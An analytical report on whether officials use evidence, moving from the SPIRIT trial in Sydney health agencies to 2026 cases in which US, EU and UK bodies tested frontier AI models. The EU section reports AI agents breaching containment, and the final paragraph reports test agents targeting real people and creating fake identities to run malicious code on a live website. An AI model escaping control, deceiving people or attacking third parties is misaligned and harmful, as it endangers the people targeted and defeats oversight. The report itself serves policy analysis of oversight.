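
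## Trials and experiments: does more capacity lead to more use of evidence?

Scores and audits can show that an office is weak, but not whether strengthening it would change its officials' use of evidence. Testing that requires strengthening some offices before others and comparing them. Researchers led by the Sax Institute did this in the SPIRIT trial with six health policy agencies in Sydney between October 2012 and December 2015.

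Randomized trials of ways to increase policy agencies' use of research are rare. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, which reports the results of the SPIRIT trial, cites a review that found 22 evaluations of such efforts published between 2001 and 2016. Only three compared randomly assigned groups, and each of these tested a single aid, such as a specially written evidence brief, whereas SPIRIT tried to change a whole agency.

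### What the six agencies received

The researchers wanted agencies with at least 20 people working on policies or programmes. They found 75 candidates on government websites, narrowed them to 16, and approached the six with the most relevant staff and the strongest focus on health. All six agreed, perhaps because they had worked with the Sax Institute for years and trusted it to assess their weaknesses.

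*Supporting Policy In health with Research* (CIPHER Investigators, 2014) set out the plan while the trial was running. Each agency would get a year of free activities, about one a month, and contribute only its staff's time. The year began with a meeting at which a researcher showed leaders their agency's survey results. In one agency, only 11 per cent of staff felt confident about commissioning research. The leaders then set goals and chose much of the remaining programme.

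Leaders attended workshops on promoting the use of research. Staff had three two-hour training sessions and met researchers to discuss subjects the agency had picked. The chief executive emailed all staff every quarter in support of research. Each agency also tried one practical service, which could be a rapid review of research, an analysis of local data or a plan for evaluating a policy.

In a stepped-wedge trial like this one, every participant eventually gets the programme, in random order. Two agencies started in the first six months, two in the second and two in the third. The researchers measured all six agencies six times, at the outset and then every six months. This let them compare agencies that had started with those still waiting, and each agency with its own earlier results.

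The share of officials who said they had recently used research to develop the content of a policy rose from 77 per cent before the programme to 89 per cent after it. The trial's statistical model, which allows for changes that would have happened over time anyway, attributes none of this rise to the programme. In a simple before-and-after study, without the trial's comparison, the programme would have looked successful.

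However, no round of measurement appears to have included both an agency that had finished the programme and one that had yet to start. The number of survey responses in each phase implies that the last two agencies started after the third round, and that the first two counted as having received the full programme only from the fourth. The estimates therefore depend on the assumption that the passage of time affected all six agencies in the same way. That is a strong assumption, because most of them were being restructured or had just been.

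### What changed

The table gives the estimated effect of the full programme on each measure. The 95 per cent interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the four kinds of research use, the effect is an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and 2 means that the odds of an official reporting that use doubled. Results in bold have intervals that exclude "no effect".

| Measure | Scale | Effect | 95% interval |
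|---|---|---|---|
| Value staff place on research (SEER) | 7–35 | 0.05 | −1.50 to 1.61 |
| **Staff confidence in using research (SEER)** | 7–35 | 1.58 | 0.12 to 3.05 |
| Value staff think the agency places on research (SEER) | 5–25 | 0.45 | −0.78 to 1.68 |
| Tools and systems, as staff see them (SEER) | 7–21 | 0.56 | −1.28 to 2.40 |
| Documented procedures (ORACLe) | 1–3 | −0.23 | −1.15 to 0.69 |
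| Support for leaders (ORACLe) | 1–3 | 0.01 | −0.52 to 0.54 |
| **Staff training (ORACLe)** | 1–3 | 1.28 | 0.50 to 2.05 |
| Research tools (ORACLe) | 1–3 | 0.50 | −0.13 to 1.14 |
| Generating new research (ORACLe) | 1–3 | 0.76 | −0.14 to 1.65 |
| Evaluating policies (ORACLe) | 1–3 | 0.37 | −0.54 to 1.29 |
| **Links with researchers (ORACLe)** | 1–3 | 0.57 | 0.15 to 0.99 |
| Read research summaries and reviews (SEER) | 0–2 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.46 |
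| Read original studies (SEER) | 0–2 | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.59 |
| Appraised research (SEER) | 0–3 | 0.07 | −0.43 to 0.57 |
| Generated research (SEER) | 0–3 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.54 |
| Interacted with researchers (SEER) | 6–24 | −0.08 | −1.70 to 1.54 |
| Conceptual use (SEER) | Odds ratio | 2.32 | 0.49 to 11.06 |
| Instrumental use (SEER) | Odds ratio | 0.94 | 0.23 to 3.89 |
| **Tactical use (SEER)** | Odds ratio | 5.03 | 1.46 to 17.39 |
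| Imposed use (SEER) | Odds ratio | 1.14 | 0.27 to 4.76 |

The total ORACLe score also rose significantly, by 2.18 points (0.21 to 4.14). The biggest gain was in staff training, which rose by 1.28, well over half the width of the scale. The researchers didn't count their own sessions as training, so the agencies seem to have added some themselves. But only one senior person per agency answered the ORACLe questions, and that person knew the agency was in the programme. The researchers also point out that the interview itself may have given leaders ideas for improvements.

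Staff confidence rose less, by about a quarter of the normal spread between officials. Greater confidence could also have drawbacks if officials' judgement hasn't improved as much.

### Eighteen measures out of twenty

According to the abstract of *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, 18 of 20 measures moved in the hoped-for direction, although most changes weren't statistically significant. The published tables show that only 17 moved that way. The three exceptions are documented procedures, interaction with researchers, and instrumental use. The odds ratio for instrumental use is 0.94, which the text mistakenly describes as above one.

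Seventeen positive results out of 20 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measures weren't independent. The same officials answered 13 of the 20 in a single survey, so one good workshop could have lifted many answers at once. If the programme did nothing and each measure were an independent coin toss, a result at least this good would turn up about once in 780 trials. If the 20 measures behaved like five independent ones, all five would come out positive by chance about once in 32 trials. A slight tendency among participants to give answers that pleased the researchers would produce the same pattern, and the participants did like the workshops. On the feedback forms, 98 per cent of answers called them interesting and 95 per cent said that the participant would probably use what they had learned.

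The significant results also need some caution, because with 20 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a programme with no effect would produce one significant result on average. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25 per cent. Only the result for staff training, at 0.22 per cent, passes, so the trial's best-supported finding is that agencies in the programme offered their staff more training in research.

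The results that weren't significant don't show that the programme failed, either, because six agencies were too few to settle the question. The interval for instrumental use runs from 0.23 to 3.89, which means that use could have fallen from 77 per cent of officials to about 44 per cent or risen to about 93 per cent. Documented procedures could have got worse by more than half the width of the scale or better by a third of it.

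The researchers think "small but worthwhile gains" are likely and larger ones possible, though they haven't yet substantiated the larger ones. That seems fair for capacity but somewhat generous for use of evidence. For example, they cite a doubling in conceptual use, where research helps officials understand an issue, but this was a doubling of the odds. Since 74 per cent of officials already reported such use, the estimate implies a rise to about 87 per cent, and the interval includes a fall.

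### More persuasion

Only tactical use of research clearly increased. The share of officials who said they had used research to persuade others rose from 59 per cent before the programme to 86 per cent afterwards.

The researchers argue that persuasion may be how research gets into policy at all, because staff need approval from senior colleagues and sometimes from ministers. This is more convincing if the officials meant persuading people who were still undecided than if they meant defending decisions already made. Makkar and colleagues define tactical use as support for a decision that somebody has already taken, but the survey question covered persuading others more generally. It would include both an AI tester who uses a result to win over an undecided minister and a press officer who looks for a study to defend last month's announcement. The evidence may well have had influence in the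 first case, but the survey can't separate the two.

### The outcome that went missing

All these results on use come from officials' descriptions of their own behaviour. The CIPHER Investigators' planned primary outcome was an expert panel's objective assessment of how agencies had used research in particular policy documents, but the results paper doesn't report it.

The paper gives a reason why SAGE, the interview about individual documents, was unsuitable for measuring change. A policy document can take more than a year to develop, so one approved soon after the programme may reflect work done before it. This concern is sensible but applies less to the agencies that started first. The trial followed them for about 18 months after their programme ended, long enough to begin and finish some documents. The researchers also carried out SAGE interviews in all six rounds. They later published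 the scores for 131 documents, but averaged them across the rounds, so readers can't compare documents from before and after the programme.

The trial plan also included documenting what the programme cost to deliver, but the results paper gives no figure and reports that a cost-benefit analysis wasn't feasible. An agency that wanted to copy SPIRIT would know that staff liked it and that training increased, but not how much to budget.

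The Sax Institute also designed and ran the programme and developed the instruments used to measure its success. It receives funding from the state health ministry, and one of the six agencies was part of that ministry. The statisticians didn't know which agency was which. That protects the calculations from bias, but not the interviews.

### Do well-equipped agencies use more research?

The same six agencies also provide non-experimental evidence. Before the programme, Makkar and colleagues collected scores for each agency's capacity (ORACLe) and use of research (SAGE). The two scores matched, both high or both low, in four of the six agencies, which weakly supports the theory. If capacity and use were unrelated, at least four of the six would still match about one time in three.

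The two agencies whose capacity and use of research didn't match are more informative. The best-equipped agency trained its staff, considered that training in performance reviews and had many links with researchers, yet its officials made only limited efforts to search for research or check its quality. The agency with the lowest capacity score used research extensively, although it had no written guidelines for making policy and no staff training. Makkar and colleagues suggest that its fairly new executive valued research but that the agency hadn't yet developed systems to support its use. If so, a leader who expects staff to use research can increase its use before those systems exist. The study didn't measure the agencies' cultures, so this explanation is an informed guess.

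In *How was research engaged with and used*, officials named what had hindered or helped the use of research in each of the 131 documents. They cited lack of time for 43 documents, or about a third. (The article gives 25 per cent, which appears to be the share of all answers, since officials could name up to three barriers.) They cited poor access to journals and databases for 34 documents, a lack of relevant research for 30, and their own limited skills for 20. The most common help, cited for 55 documents, was having colleagues who knew how to use research.

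None of the barriers predicted how much research officials looked for or used. This is surprising, because an official with two days to write a document should find less research than one with two months. One explanation is that people notice a barrier only when they run into it. The agency that used research least reported no barrier for eight of its 17 documents. Its staff seldom looked for research, and so seldom ran into barriers, because they believed that little relevant research existed and, for about a third of their documents, had to follow legislation or another body's policy.

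Staff at an AI office could give equally misleading answers to a survey about barriers to using evidence. If they never ask a company for incident logs, they won't list missing logs as a problem. If they complain about slow computers instead, their director might conclude that they need faster ones.

Officials with access to consultants obtained more kinds of research and appraised it more thoroughly. Relationships with researchers were also associated with a wider range of research. But neither was associated with greater use of what the officials found. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about bought-in expertise, since outsiders seem to have helped officials find and judge research more than apply it. However, the agencies weren't assigned consultants at random, and may have hired them for their most difficult documents, where research was harder to apply anyway.

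The officials were weakest at checking the quality of research, averaging 3.2 on SAGE's scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.9 for using it to persuade. One official complained of having no real guidance on how to screen studies. Using more research isn't obviously an improvement if nobody has checked its quality.

### Willing officials and agencies that can act

SPIRIT targeted individuals and organisations at the same time, so its results can't show which mattered more. They do show that individuals and organisations can change separately. Staff became more confident and their agencies offered more training, but there was no sign that the agencies' written procedures changed. The value staff placed on research also hardly changed. It started at 28.8 out of 35, so most of these officials were already willing to use research, and their scores had little room to rise.

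They often lacked things that were outside their control. One official said that colleagues knew how to critique a study, but that management didn't always support doing so because staff would never get through their work. Another six hours of training wouldn't help that official, but a manager might by dropping two less important tasks.

Giving people evidence doesn't guarantee that they will want to use it, either. *How was research engaged with and used* cites a study of six English health commissioning groups, the local bodies that bought health services. On-demand access to a service that summarised research didn't significantly increase the groups' intentions to use research.

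*Policymakers' experience of a capacity-building intervention* (Haynes, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) examines why the six Sydney agencies responded differently to SPIRIT, drawing on observations of 59 workshops and 76 interviews. Almost everyone liked the workshops, but opinions varied more about the data collection and the value of the programme as a whole. Haynes and colleagues tentatively suggest that responses depended on, among other things, whether staff accepted that they needed to use more research, whether they had a say in the programme, whether their leaders argued for it convincingly, and whether somebody inside the agency could adapt it to local work. If they are right, a standard course for every department that deals with AI would probably work well in some and annoy staff in others.

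### What carries over to frontier AI

None of the officials in these studies worked on AI. The usual objection to applying the results, that health policy rests on settled, public research and allows plenty of time, is only partly true of the Sydney agencies. Officials said that 51 of the 131 documents (39 per cent) concerned subjects on which there was little research, and they wrote many documents in days or weeks. An AI adviser with three weeks before a model's release would also have little research to draw on and little time.

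The way these officials handled scarce research is worrying, because scarce evidence needs more checking and checking was what they did least. One said that the usual criteria were hard to apply and that "because it is so limited, any research is relevant in a way". In health, this might mean relying on a small foreign trial. In frontier AI, it could mean accepting a developer's safety report because no other document exists, even though the developer chose the tests.

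Access to evidence is a much bigger difference. A health agency can buy a journal subscription, but an AI office has to negotiate with a company for its logs or for a model without safeguards. SPIRIT included nothing comparable to that negotiation, so it tested only part of the capacity an AI office needs.

The training would also need to change. Four of the six agencies asked for a session on appraising research, which taught them how to judge whether a review is reliable and applies to their work. This suits a field where others have already reviewed the original studies. An official who receives test results for an unreleased model usually has no such review, and has to ask how many attempts the testers allowed and whether they counted refusals as failures. Six hours is probably too little to learn that. The SPIRIT researchers meant their sessions to arouse interest and didn't expect them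 to be enough to build skills, and they cite courses for public health staff that lasted up to six weeks.

Greater confidence in using evidence is also riskier in AI than in health. Officials who become readier to rely on a good health review will usually be better informed, but those who become readier to rely on an AI benchmark score may be more easily misled, because such scores are harder to interpret. A trial with officials who work on AI would therefore have to measure whether their judgements became more accurate, as well as whether they used more evidence.

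The law may also affect the use of evidence differently in the AI Office. In Sydney, officials whose documents had to follow legislation saw less need for research, because the main choices had already been made. The AI Act leaves the Commission with choices and requires it to justify them, since it can't fine a company without evidence of an infringement. Imposed use, the least common kind in the 131 documents, could therefore become routine in the AI Office. Officials would then have to put evidence on file, but they could still misread it.

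## Cases from 2026: when findings did and did not reach a decision

Nobody appears to have run a trial like SPIRIT with officials who work on AI, so the best evidence on whether they use test results comes from individual decisions. The method is to trace one finding from the test to an adviser and then to a decision, and check at each step who saw it, who could judge it, and what changed as a result.

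A warning might not reach hospitals because a manager left the result out of a briefing, an adviser misread the result, or the minister decided not to send the warning. These failures need different remedies, but they look the same to the hospitals.

If good testers briefed the right officials and the officials still decided on other grounds, that one case shows that good testing and a briefing don't guarantee influence. It doesn't show how often this happens. A single case also can't show what the officials would have done without the finding, unless someone recorded their plans beforehand.

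Bias in the sources could also make the two countries look more different than they are. Much of the information about the American centre in 2026 comes from unnamed officials, who are more likely to talk to journalists when they are unhappy. Much of the British evidence comes from ministers, who tend to mention their testing institute when it supports what they are doing.

### The US: tests that continued after publication stopped

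Until June 2026, the American centre, then still called CAISI, published some of its assessments. It reported on the weaknesses of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and on the company's newer V4 Pro model on 1 May 2026. These findings reached at least the Senate. In its letter, the Office of Senator Budd cites both reports and argues that they help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

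The centre's leadership was already unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press.

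On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified tests of cyber capabilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The White House had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. The newspaper did not name its sources, and the White House statement it quoted praised Cairncross but did not address the instruction.

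Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model attacks computer networks could help attackers. That reason is weaker for DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can download and test. The halt has also been long for a temporary measure. The order gave agencies until 1 August to develop their classified benchmarks, and the Associated Press was still describing publication as stopped on 8 November, 14 weeks later. Other parts of the order may take longer to implement, but no source gives a date for publication to resume.

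Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. His office released the letter four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat, raised the same problem in August. Neither request had any visible effect by November, although Budd belongs to the president's party.

The halt didn't stop the centre from testing models or briefing officials, so its findings could still have influenced decisions in private. The best case for checking this is the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos was unusually good at cyberattacks. The centre, which is part of the department, seems to have tested Mythos days before the model went offline, according to Transformer. The centre's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received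 a briefing on the model's technical capabilities.

The finding therefore reached someone who could judge it. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on what happened next, and attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president. Its article repeats a Politico list of seven officials who gave their views when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and Cairncross, but nobody from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

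This is fairly good evidence that the centre didn't have a leading role in the decision, but weaker evidence that its tests had no influence. Someone on the list may have read the results, or learned the same facts from Anthropic or the National Security Agency. In the second case, the centre's test might have changed nothing because officials already knew the results. A dated record of the meetings would help show which happened, but the administration hasn't published one.

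### Closer to the president, further from the public

The White House seems to have begun helping to run the centre before the executive order. CNA, relaying a report from October, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage it. A White House official attributed the planned transfer of three senior staff to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

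In the autumn the centre changed its name to CAISSI. On 4 October President Trump announced another body above or alongside it, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four runs a body that specialises in testing AI models.

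The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, a Bulgarian article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. If the period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. If the force's report refers to the centre's unpublished tests, that would be good evidence that the force had read them.

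On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department on paper, and an informal arrangement may leave no written rule about who can delay a finding or ask for changes to it.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief in charge frames AI safety as a national security matter, with the secrecy this involves, and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

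Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Even excellent reports from an independent office have no effect if nobody consults it. The export-control decision gives the argument for closeness some support. If access to the president determined who made that decision, moving the centre's experts closer to him might get their next finding considered.

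Access to the president would be less worrying if the centre still published its work. Suppose it tests 20 models and finds serious problems in six. If it publishes every result, the public learns that 30 per cent of the models had problems. If officials release only the 14 good results, readers will think that none did, even though every published report is accurate. This would be more misleading than publishing nothing, and outsiders couldn't detect it without knowing how many models the centre had tested.

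No available source documents an altered finding. Burns's removal is evidence that politics affects who leads the centre, but not that it changes the centre's results. However, staff who saw a director lose his job after four days may write more cautiously, and that would leave no record.

Congress may soon obtain better information. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. An inquiry into the export controls could request the centre's test results and the dates officials received them.

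### The EU: questions first, decisions later

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the AI Office couldn't compel the company to provide anything. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen pointed to the Office's technical staff and said companies would not have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models until August. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model. No source shows whether ENISA tested Mythos or what the AI Office learned from it.

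In spring, the process may have failed at its first step, obtaining a test result. Officials had heard of a potentially dangerous model, but there is no public sign that they had a European test result to pass on. More staff might have helped them read what Anthropic had published, but Anthropic still decided whether to grant access to the model.

The Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them, sending its first requests in late August. It asked more than 30 companies about their training data and about copyright, questions that had little to do with dangerous capabilities. According to Mondaq, these companies hadn't published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. The Office sent separate questions on safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission did not publish the developers'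 names.

Those safety questions covered how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. By early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The loss-of-control incidents took longer to lead to formal questions. According to The Indian Express, a Commission official said on 31 July, after private briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic, that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. At the special meeting of the EU Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen also cited incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The panel then contributed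 to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Accounts differ on when the Office sent these questions. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that they had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission approached the companies in October. Virkkunen's account is first-hand, but both could be right if the Office wrote to the companies more than once. If her date is right, the Office sent the incident questions more than three months after the companies' disclosures.

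Virkkunen also explained why the Office needed to ask. The companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the reports didn't give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If so, a company could truthfully report everything it knew and still leave incidents out.

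The European Commission's summary of the questions lists three subjects: every instance of a model breaching containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. These are sensible questions, but the summary doesn't mention the number of relevant test runs, which officials need to calculate a breach rate. The full questions may include it.

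The official's remark on 31 July shows that the Commission was considering formal action ten weeks before the panel's special meeting. The panel therefore probably influenced the content of the Office's questions more than the decision to ask them. The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel, so even that influence is hard to assess. Officials could have thought of the three published subjects themselves, while a specialist might contribute a precise request for a particular kind of log.

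Both companies have replied to the incident questions, on 24 November according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. The replies aren't public. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. As of that report, the evidence had led the Commission to question the companies and possibly to plan proceedings, but the Commission had not announced a decision.

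Even a clear answer from the companies might not settle what the Commission can do, because there is a dispute over whether the Act covers models that companies are still testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this dispute. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

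Under the official's argument, the Office needs evidence that an incident had effects in the EU, whereas the other argument would require records of what the companies knew about the risks before they ran the tests. The published questions cover effects in the EU and later changes to risk assessment, so the replies may be more useful for the official's argument.

Politics could also affect the outcome. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the US. If the Commission waits until January, outsiders won't know whether its experts needed more time or its leaders wanted to avoid a dispute.

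### The UK: one test and a letter to businesses

The British case begins with the same family of models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model did somewhat better than earlier ones on separate hacking puzzles and much better on simulated multi-step attacks.

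The hardest result to dismiss came from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take human experts around 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

With three successes in ten tries, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing, so an attacker with a larger computing budget might do better. But the AI Security Institute says these simulations use small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

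In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in five. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This is stronger evidence of progress because no model had solved that simulation before.

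The April finding reached ministers quickly. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited the institute's test in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They called Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model the institute had assessed before. They asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice, and join its free warning service.

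The ministers' letter to businesses is a documented use of the institute's evaluation, but it is less certain that the evaluation influenced their decision to write. Anthropic's announcement had already attracted attention, and OpenAI had expanded its cyber programme the night before the ministers wrote. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre published a letter in the Financial Times at about the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Ministers might have written without the institute's test, but they would have had to rely more on claims by the companies selling the models.

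The test probably had little effect on the advice. Kendall and Jarvis write that the recommended steps are the same ones that protect against ordinary cyberattacks. At most, the finding changed when they repeated the advice and how urgently. That can still be valuable, and the advice suits the evidence, because a model that defeats undefended networks is a good reason to start defending them. The ministers could have strengthened their case by saying that the test networks were undefended, but their letter leaves out the test conditions.

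The letter also simplifies another finding. The ministers write that the capabilities of frontier models are doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. The institute's measure is narrower. It tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That length would grow eightfold in a year at the new rate, compared with a little under threefold at the old one. A business leader who read the letter could reasonably but wrongly conclude that AI was improving this fast at everything.

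Other policies are harder to connect to the test. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalls that after Mythos found thousands of software weaknesses, the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. Ritchie doesn't link this warning to the institute's evaluation. In their letter, the ministers mentioned a cybersecurity bill, which was already going through Parliament, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". The government later set 9 December as the plan's publication date, almost eight months after the letter.

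The finding also didn't lead to new duties for Anthropic. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and Ritchie complained in August 2026 that it still hadn't delivered them. The evaluation led ministers to make requests of thousands of businesses that might be attacked, but there is no record that it led them to ask anything of Anthropic.

### From the institute to the Prime Minister

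On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. It warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham's office published the letter the next day.

On 30 November, Burnham quoted the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee, including the institute's statement that it remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). This is a good sign, because statements of uncertainty are often dropped before advice reaches a minister. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

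The letter alone does not explain these decisions. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions Burnham's conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry that he suspected involved AI tools. The attack is the more likely reason he ordered a review of all departments' cyber defences. The plan for the institute to publish details of new international standards is more closely connected to the institute's own work, because the letter proposed voluntary standards.

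The letter reached a more powerful reader than the April test did, but some of its evidence was weaker. According to Inc. Russia, many of the letter's figures were developers' estimates. OpenAI, for example, estimated that its researchers each directed agents that did almost six working days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The institute acknowledged that it relied on such figures, since it can't easily check how OpenAI's employees spend their time, whereas it could test Mythos itself.

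Members of Parliament found it harder to reach the institute than ministers did. In July the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting, and the request went unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may have been an oversight, but a committee that can't question the testers has to rely on ministers' account of their findings.

The institute's access to models also proved unreliable. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic released the model without submitting it for British testing, the first time it had done so. The institute wrote that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models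 from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it isn't clear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He added that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. If a company or a foreign government keeps the testers out, ministers who would listen to a warning about a new model may never get one.

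### How far each finding got

| | US: tests before the export controls | EU: the loss-of-control incidents | UK: the April test of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity** | Staff who could test the model and discuss it with officials | A small supervisory unit, with questions from the panel | Staff with difficult simulations ready to use |
| **Access** | Voluntary | Company reports, then formal questions | Voluntary, and interrupted for a later model |
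| **Independence** | The White House removed a director and has a growing role in management | The Commission decides, under political pressure from the US | Part of a ministry, and dependent on developers' consent |
| **Publication** | Stopped by June | Subjects of the questions published, but not the replies | Results published |
| **Furthest documented step** | Technical meetings with officials | Replies under assessment | A ministers' letter that cites the test |

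The American and British cases are the most similar. Both bodies got voluntary access to a model from the Mythos family and had staff who could test it, but neither could order anyone to act on the result. In the US, the advisers' finding seems not to have reached the people who decided, while in Britain it was in a ministerial letter within days. A shortage of testing skill can't easily explain the difference.

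One possible explanation is that the British institute had a better route to ministers. Transformer describes its close links with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's chief technology officer was an AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Another is that the British decision was much easier. Ministers can easily remind businesses to update their software, whereas restricting a model affects a large company, its customers and foreign governments. The British institute might have had no more influence than the American centre if its test had implied that Anthropic should delay a release.

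The American decision was also the more drastic of the two, although the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on it. A government can therefore take strong action on AI while making little use of its own technical evidence. Judging the two countries' use of evidence by the strength of their policies would rank them in the wrong order.

In the EU, the obstacle during the spring was access, because the Office had no power to demand it. By late November the Office had the companies' answers. The remaining tasks were to judge them, work out whether the law applied, and decide whether to act. The panel's expertise can help with judging the answers, but the decision to act belongs to the Commission's political leaders.

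None of the three bodies can both choose what to test and publish the result without anyone's consent. The British institute has come closest in practice. In August, according to The Indian Express, it disclosed that agents in its own cyber tests had targeted real people and organisations, and that one had created fake online identities while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website. An institute that wanted only to please its ministers might not have disclosed this, but the disclosure didn't require ministers to change a policy, so it doesn't show what would happen if a finding contradicted one.
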